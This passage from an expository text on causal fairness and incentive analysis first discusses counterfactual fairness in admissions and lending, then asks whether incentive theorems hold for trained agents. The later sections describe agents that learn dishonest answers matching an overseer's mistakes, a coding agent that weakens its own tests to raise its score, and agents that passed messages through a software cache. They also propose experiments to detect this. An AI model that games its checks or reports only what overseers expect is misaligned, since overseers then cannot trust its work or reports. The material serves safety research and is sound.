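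The two methods tested on PowerED, additive repair and rank matching, also assume that a person's real state determines the twin's, so under that assumption the theorem doesn't apply to the policies they produce. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact counterfactuals to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ between people. That seems right, but the lottery also depends on demanding exact fairness. Suppose most people would keep nearly the same rank in the other group. If the policy admitted the top half of each group, only a few applicants near the cut-offs would get a different decision from their twins. A designer who tolerates a little unfairness can use that policy, but exact fairness requires a lottery, however unlikely large changes in rank are. The theorem also doesn't establish how much a fair policy loses, which could be very little.

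### Fairness as a limit on welfare

Defenders of counterfactual fairness can reply that fairness limits how a college may pursue good results, so worse results don't count against it. Anti-discrimination law sets this kind of limit when it forbids an employer to reject someone for their race, even if doing so would be profitable.

The reply exposes a gap in the welfare argument, because the decision-makers in the theorem care only about outcomes such as graduation and the make-up of the class. They don't include the applicants, or anyone who thinks race should make no difference to an applicant's chances, whatever the results. In the example, a low scorer in the target group has a 50% chance of admission under the lottery but 25% under the alternative, which gives low scorers in the other group no chance.

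That reply is still awkward as a defense of the lottery, which gives the target group fewer places and more students who fail to graduate. People who support counterfactual fairness because they want to help a disadvantaged group have reason to reject it in this case.

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, put welfare before fairness. Their planner first discards any policy that could be changed to make one group better off without making the other worse off, then picks the fairest of those left. In their example, a planner could make a benefit perfectly equal by giving it to nobody. Their method rules this out because someone could have had the benefit. If the law requires a particular kind of fairness, however, the planner has to impose it at the start and accept the loss of welfare. The method therefore doesn't settle whether fairness should rank below welfare.

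A college can also separate predictions from decisions. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the definition constrains a predictor and is compatible with many aims. A coin toss satisfies it, and so can a predictor trained to be as accurate as the constraint allows. The college could use the fair predictions to rank applicants and then apply other rules, such as a minimum intake from some background. These rules can serve other goals, but the final decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair.

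### Can one change a person's race and keep the rest?

In the lending model, group is a variable that an analyst can set. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that sex or race can be set this way. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one mechanism without changing the others.

They use religion to illustrate the problem. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity implies that one could send all Catholics to Saturday services at a synagogue instead without changing the other effects of being Catholic. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between hydrogen atoms and water, rather than causal.

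Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same holds for sex. In a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, the university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram treats the choice of department as an effect of sex, which an analyst can hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of men with mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. An admissions officer who disliked attached earlobes would be irrational, but nobody would call that dislike discrimination in the usual sense unless society already treated people differently because of their earlobes. On their view, the diagram removes the facts that make sex discrimination wrong.

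They accept that individuals can differ from the pattern, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does. A defender of counterfactual fairness can build on this, because the criterion changes one applicant's group and keeps society as it is. But it also requires something about the applicant to stay the same, which in the lending model is U = 0.5. If life in group 0 shaped this person's schooling, ambitions and choice of job, it is hard to say what U refers to.

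Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask designers to state what they take race to be. Sceptics deny that races exist, and constructivists hold that social forces and power created them. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that setting race by hand may fit only the outdated view of race as a biological trait. This conclusion is too quick, since a social position can also have effects. Silva dismisses the general argument that race can't be a cause because it has many parts. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) adds that a decision that hasn't happened yet can't be part of what someone's race already is. This argument separates a person's racial group from the loan decision, but not from their income.

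Their other objection is harder to answer. A lender refuses a mortgage to Nora, a Latina who earns $40,000. The claim "if she had earned $60,000, she would have received it" is fairly clear, but the meaning of "if she had not been Latina, she would have received it" depends on which alternative Nora we imagine. Two people can disagree about that without either making a factual mistake.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also inaccurately describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same. The definition lets income change along with group. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) uses this to answer an earlier version of Kohler-Hausmann's critique. It compares a person who complains of discrimination with people who resemble that person's counterfactual. The refused applicant would be compared with members of group 1 whose incomes are near 6.5, rather than near 4.5.

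### Perceived attributes and unfair paths

Greiner and Rubin proposed changing perceived race instead of race itself. Researchers do this when they send employers the same CV under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people have no agreed perception of race either. This matters less for software, because an analyst can list exactly which inputs it receives.

The drawback is that the test then detects only how an agent uses a label or a signal of that label. The lending agent would therefore pass, and so would a PowerED agent that never sees ethnicity.

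*Which Effect of Race?* (2026) also takes the decision-maker's perspective, but compares responses to two different people without holding everything else about them equal, so the comparison can again include differences in income. The analyst must then choose which two people to compare, and choosing typical members of each group moves the result back towards the gap between 30% and 70%.

Another reply is to break race into parts. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites Sen and Wasow's description of race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which can be changed. Similarly, path-specific fairness lets people declare which causal paths from group membership to the decision are unfair, and changes group membership only along those paths.

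Suppose that 0.4 of the 2-unit gap between the groups' incomes comes from unequal pay for the same work, and 1.6 from differences in schooling. Whether the refusal is judged fair depends on which of these causes counts as unfair.

| Paths declared unfair | Income with those paths changed | Decision | Is the refusal fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only direct use of group | 4.5 | Refusal | Yes |
| Unequal pay | 4.9 | Refusal | Yes |
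| Schooling | 6.1 | Loan | No |
| Both | 6.5 | Loan | No |

Every row uses the same policy, applicant and causal model. A lender who regards income as a legitimate measure of ability to repay will choose the first row, and someone who thinks lenders shouldn't pass on earlier injustice will choose the last. In the second row, the agent is fair only to this applicant. It is unfair to someone with an income of 4.8, because they would have had 5.2 without unequal pay.

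Path-specific fairness usefully makes this value judgement explicit, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. It relies on modularity even more than the original definition does, because it requires pay and schooling to be separate mechanisms that can be changed independently. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids that assumption by using backtracking counterfactuals, but the analyst then has to decide which earlier conditions would have been different.

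### Is it just equal rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that the causal model in counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to demographic parity. They offer a proof in each direction between the two criteria.

The argument for the first claim, that counterfactually fair predictions give equal rates across groups, assumes that people's noise is independent of their group. A counterfactually fair prediction has the same distribution whichever group a person is assigned, so averaging over everyone gives equal rates. The argument is correct under that assumption, and an appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness* had already given conditions under which equal rates follow. The assumption fails in the variant where neighbourhood determines both group and income.

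A counterfactually fair rule can also have unequal approval rates because of who applies. Suppose only people with incomes of at least 4 ask for a loan. Every applicant from group 0 then has U ≥ 0, while those from group 1 need only U ≥ −2. The averaging rule lends when U ≥ 0, so it approves every applicant from group 0 but only some from group 1, even though it treats each applicant the same as their twin. Silva agrees with Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic that this kind of selection is a serious difficulty for causal fairness.

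The converse, that a predictor with equal rates is counterfactually fair, is more doubtful. Rosenblatt and Witter take any such predictor and define the person's hidden trait as its output. Predicting from that trait is then counterfactually fair, because in their model changing the group doesn't change the trait. The perverse lender that approves group 1 at incomes of 6 or more and group 0 below 4 would also pass, with "approved" as the hidden trait. They acknowledge that the equivalence fails once someone specifies a causal model, and claim only that one can build a model in which it holds. Such a model may not show what would have happened to an applicant in the real world, which is what the applicant wants to know.

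Silva gives a counterexample. Suppose a person's score would be X0 in group 0 and X1 in group 1, and both follow bell curves. The predictor is the person's score relative to their own group,

Ŷ = (X − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Both groups then have the same distribution of predictions. Whether an individual's prediction would change with their group depends on the correlation ρ between X0 and X1, which nobody can observe, as with the outcomes of two treatments. If a lender approves the top half of each group, the results are:

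| Correlation ρ | Approval rate in each group | People whose decision would differ in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |

The two definitions therefore differ. Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is stronger when applied to practice, because many methods assume a correlation of 1. With one decision, one feature and no common causes, matching ranks between groups and approving the top half of each group selects the same people as a simple method for equalising approval rates.

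On law-school data, two simple methods that rescale each group's outcomes had prediction errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for a full causal model and 0.881 with no fairness constraint. There were no statistically significant differences between groups for any of the three constrained methods. These results are a fair reason to try the simple methods first if the goal is equal rates. They can't show which method is counterfactually fairest, because nobody knows the students' true counterfactuals.

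### Fair at every step and worse off later

So far a loan has always raised the borrower's next income by 1. Suppose instead that a loan raises income by 1 only for people with incomes of at least 5, and that anyone below 5 defaults and loses 1. The refused applicant and their twin start with incomes of 4.5 and 6.5, and the lender makes two decisions.

| Policy | Applicant's incomes | Twin's incomes |
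|---|---|---|
| Original agent, which lends at 5 or more | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 |
| Averaging rule, which lends to both | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 |
| Refuse both | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 |

The average of the two incomes stays at 5.5, so the averaging rule lends to both each time and is fair at both decisions. But the applicant ends with an income of 2.5 instead of 4.5, and the gap between the two incomes grows from 2 to 6. Under the original, unfair agent, it grows only to 4.

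Planning ahead doesn't solve this. A fair agent has to treat the applicant and the twin alike. It can lend to both, which harms the applicant; refuse both, which leaves the twin 2 worse off; or give both the same odds of a loan, which does some of each. The original agent leaves each of them at least as well off as any of these policies would, and at least one of them better off. When a loan always added 1, the same averaging rule stopped the gap from growing. Whether the rule helps or harms therefore depends on the effect of the action, here what a loan does to someone with an income of 4.5, and not on the effect of group.

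Researchers often call this problem delayed impact, after the title of a 2018 paper by Liu, Dean and colleagues. Silva illustrates it with a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers. A counterfactually fair prediction is based on how the business would do without the prejudice, but the prejudice could still make the real business fail. He suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, and spreading the cost of failure through public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks. In the table, a fund that covered the applicant's losses would keep their income at 4.5. Nobody except whoever pays for the fund would then be worse off under the averaging rule than under the original agent.

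### People whose outcomes nobody sees

To judge whether a loan would help the refused applicant, the bank needs to know how similar people fared with loans. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, April 2026) examines why banks often lack this information. A bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid, and it has less data about groups that lenders used to exclude.

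At the first decision, the lending agent observes repayments from 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, but none from anyone with an income under 5. Its records would be the same even if people with incomes of 4.5 would usually repay, so retraining on those records can't correct the mistake of refusing them loans. A fairness repair that learns from the same records has the same problem, because they contain no evidence about the effect of lending to people with incomes below 5.

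Lee and colleagues propose exploration, in which the agent grants some loans it would otherwise refuse, and more of them where it is less certain. They distinguish this from affirmative action because the extra loans depend on uncertainty, not group membership. In their simulations, even a simple version improved measures of fairness without reducing the lender's overall results. This is evidence that exploration can work, but simulations don't establish that it would work at a real bank.

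Exploration can also conflict with counterfactual fairness. If the agent is less certain about group 0 because it has fewer records of that group, an applicant may have a better chance of an exploratory loan than their twin. Giving both the same chance would avoid this, but pairing them relies on the causal model. Lee and colleagues also warn that randomness can give similar people different results, which may break European anti-discrimination law.

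A lender may need to make many loans to estimate a repayment rate accurately. Out of 500 applicants from group 0, about 100 have incomes between 4 and 5. If their repayment rate is 60%, lending to ten of them would estimate it with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and lending to all 100 would reduce that to about 5. If loans at those incomes do harm borrowers, the people who defaulted would have been harmed in order to produce the estimate.

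## Do incentive analyses hold for trained agents?

The theorems about incentives describe optimal policies in an analyst's diagram, but training doesn't always produce an optimal policy. For example, an agent that never sees whether people with incomes of 4.5 repay may keep refusing them good loans.

A trained agent can depart from that picture in several ways. The recommendation agent does better with the polarising post only because the post changes the user's opinions, and an agent that has rarely tried the post may not have learned this. Another agent may have learned a different goal in training, such as showing posts with large pictures. A third may act through a path that the diagram omits, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a software cache as a message board.

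Omitted paths matter most when designers use a diagram to rule out an incentive, because a missing arrow can make an unsafe design look safe. Adding an arrow can only add possible incentives, so an unnecessary one causes a false alarm at worst.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. This is the main reason to expect incentive analyses to fit better as agents improve.

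The agent makes one decision and has a known utility function. The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, for example by adding 1 to every income or setting every income to 5. The analyst can also hide some of the agent's inputs, or choose between interventions at random, with known odds. The agent knows which change applies and responds with a policy. Its regret δ is the most expected utility it loses under any of these changes, compared with the best policy for that change.

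If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. If δ is small, each recovered probability has an error of at most γ(δ), which grows in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret.

The theorem has three main conditions:

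- The decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the utility.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.

It also allows rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

The first condition excludes every chain of arrows from the decision through some variable to the utility, so the 2024 theorem covers no agent that could have a control incentive. Richens and Everitt used the condition mainly to simplify the proofs and expected to be able to drop it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect their environment.

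### Two treatments

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains the proof with an example in which an agent chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. The analyst sets this variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and finds the value at which the agent switches treatments.

Suppose treatment A works only on strain 1 of an infection and B only on strain 2. The agent wants to cure as many patients as possible. It believes that A cures a share p of patients with strain 1, and B a share q of those with strain 2. If a patient has strain 1 with probability α, the agent gives A when

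αp > (1 − α)q.

If it switches from B to A at α = 0.4, then 0.4p = 0.6q, so it believes that p is 1.5 times q.

To find p, the analyst changes the mixture. With probability β the patient has strain 1, and otherwise the patient is someone B is certain to cure and A is certain not to cure. The agent now gives A when βp > 1 − β. If it switches at β = 0.625, the analyst can infer from its choices alone that it believes p = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and so q = 0.4.

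An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimates less precise. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.4, the first mixture gives:

| Largest regret, as a share of patients cured | Where the agent may switch | Inferred ratio of p to q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.39–0.41 | 1.44–1.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.35–0.45 | 1.22–1.86 |
| 0.40 | 0–0.80 | 0.25 or more |

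When regret is small, the error grows roughly in proportion to it, as the theorem requires. With a regret of 0.40, the agent could give everyone A, and its choices would reveal almost nothing.

All this assumes that the agent wants only cures. Suppose another agent believes that each drug cures 40% of patients with its own strain, but values a cure by A 1.5 times as much, perhaps because its owner makes A. It would switch at the same two points. The analyst could detect the preference with a third mixture, of patients whom only A would cure and patients whom only B would cure. This agent would switch when the first group made up 0.4 of the mixture, while one that valued all cures equally would switch at 0.5. But this test works only if the agent believes what it is told about the patients. An incentive analysis needs both the agent's goal and its model, and Levine notes that, without further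 assumptions, the same behaviour always fits many combinations of the two.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. Its theorem allows actions to have later consequences, so it covers agents that could have control incentives. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

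A goal can have up to n stages, which the agent must complete in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The analyst can then estimate the probability that an action leads from one state to another by having the agent choose between two goals. Both involve repeating the action many times, but one requires the transition to occur at most k times and the other requires it to occur more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it chose. The value of k at which its choice switches, divided by the number of attempts, estimates the probability.

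If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| True probability P | Stages n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

In the third row, the agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but its policy still determines the probability to within 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. In the fourth row, the largest error is twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. This matters for safety because the events that designers worry about, such as the failure of a safeguard, are often rare.

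Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on trained agents, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, but the environment is tiny compared with a company's computer network.

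*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, agents that act at random, and less general agents.

The recovered model also leaves out some causal facts. It predicts the next state but doesn't show which variables within a state cause which others. An agent could therefore reach every goal in the lending world without learning whether group causes income or neighbourhood causes both. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes in the environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

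### Does the agent use the model?

Both theorems concern what an outsider can compute from an agent's behaviour. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the term "world model" misleading. An agent has a world model in the usual sense if some part of it represents the world and it consults that part when it decides. The 2024 theorem doesn't show that agents have such a part. In principle, an agent that only looked up the best policy for each intervention in a huge table would satisfy the theorem.

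Richens and colleagues prove that a policy encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent plans with it. They state this limit themselves, so it is not a flaw in the proofs.

 

The post's other objection is that the agent learns of each intervention from outside the causal graph, whereas a real agent has to notice changes through its own sensors. Richens and Everitt have a good answer. An agent that copes without being told of a change could also cope if told, by ignoring the message, so it needs to know at least as much as an agent that is told. The range of changes that the agent has to handle is still unrealistic, since it includes local interventions on every variable in the environment.

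Researchers have to intervene on an agent's internals to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite work by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, but weaker evidence about incentives, because predicting legal moves doesn't require working out what a move would achieve.

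A more capable agent can still act in ways the diagram doesn't predict, because its model approximates its real environment, including any paths the analyst forgot to draw. It is closer to optimal, but also more likely to find and use those paths.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

A capable agent may not have the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to show why. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. If a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one with the wrong goal.

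For example, a company could train its recommendation agent on sessions with a single post. The neutral post gets 0.5 clicks and the polarising one 0.4, so the neutral post is best whether the agent's goal is clicks on this post or clicks over the whole session. In sessions with two posts, an agent with the whole-session goal would switch to the polarising post. A diagram that shows only the single-post goal contains no incentive to change opinions, but the trained agent may have one.

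Friedl and colleagues apply this result to the harder problem of training an AI to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. If the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the correct answer, the honest answer and the truthful answer are the same. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a way to train honesty, but someone has to judge which answers are correct.

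Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the agent has to predict whether each is correct. The main results cover two cases:

1. The engineer makes predictable mistakes. If 30 labels are wrong because the engineer always misses the same kind of bug, an agent that predicts the engineer's labels scores 1,000 and an honest one scores 970. Every agent that is optimal in training is therefore dishonest about those 30.
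2. The engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Both agents score 1,000, so a training method that is indifferent between them may produce either. Given code with a subtler bug, the first agent would call it correct whenever the engineer would, even if its own model showed the bug.

The first result follows almost directly from scoring the agent on agreement with the engineer. The second, the impossibility theorem, shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all of it is correct.

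The theorem doesn't show how likely a dishonest agent is. It also applies only to training methods that favour neither agent. A method that examined the agent's internals might favour the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring feedback from interpretability tools in future work.

The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of a single variable. The results on truthfulness and predictable mistakes depend on the conditions of the 2024 theorem, including the one that excludes control incentives. Without shared variables, honesty would probably be harder to obtain, because the agent may have no variable that matches the question.

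Developers can't establish what an agent is trying to influence by asking it, because an agent trained on people's approval of its answers may have learned to give the answers they expect.

### Removing an incentive through training

Some training methods try to remove an incentive. Path-specific objectives exclude effects along a particular causal path from the reward. Myopic optimisation with approval instead rewards each action for its immediate result, plus an overseer's judgement of where it is likely to lead. Rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing in training from a plan whose payoff the overseer doesn't foresee or approve of.

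In the recommendation example, the agent learns to show the neutral post if the overseer adds nothing to either post's score. But if the overseer expects the polarising post to bring more clicks later and adds 0.2 to its score, its total rises from 0.4 to 0.6, above the neutral post's 0.5, and the incentive returns. The method therefore depends on the overseer recognising manipulation.

Myopic agents, which pursue only immediate goals, also lose the guarantee that their behaviour reveals a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The choices can show that one action is more likely than another to reach a goal, but not how likely either is. Training that makes an agent less inclined to plan may therefore also make it harder to infer what it knows from its behaviour.

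### A test on a frontier agent

A control incentive depends on a link between the agent's action and its score, so a developer can test for the incentive by cutting that link. For example, a coding agent might be scored on how many tests its program passes and also be able to edit the file containing the tests. The diagram has a path from the agent's edits through the test file to the score, which implies that the agent may have an incentive to weaken the tests.

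1. Write down the prediction before running anything, including which edits count as weakening a test.
2. Give the agent the same tasks under two conditions. In one, the score comes from the file it can edit. In the other, it comes from a locked copy, and the agent can check that its edits don't affect the score.
3. Compare how often it weakens the tests.
4. In a third condition, instruct the agent to weaken a test, to confirm that it can.

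| Type of agent | Editable tests | Locked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens tests to raise its score | Weakens them | Stops |
| Weakens tests out of habit | Weakens them | Continues |
| Doesn't pursue the score this way | Leaves them alone | Leaves them alone |

Only the first row fits the incentive analysis. An agent that doesn't believe the copy is locked would match the second row. The developer should therefore also check what the agent writes about the scoring, although written reasoning can mislead. An agent that suspects a test may match the third row, and steering its activations could help reveal that suspicion.

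The experiment needs many runs if tampering is rare. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 5% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a developer needs about 430 runs per condition. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs per condition.

This tests how a finished agent responds to the scoring it is told about. To test whether a training method removes the incentive, the developer would have to train the same model twice, once scored on the editable file and once on the locked copy. Both trained agents would then face new tasks in which weakening the tests would raise the score. If the agent trained on the locked copy weakened them as often as the other, removing the path from the training objective would not have changed what the agent learned to do.
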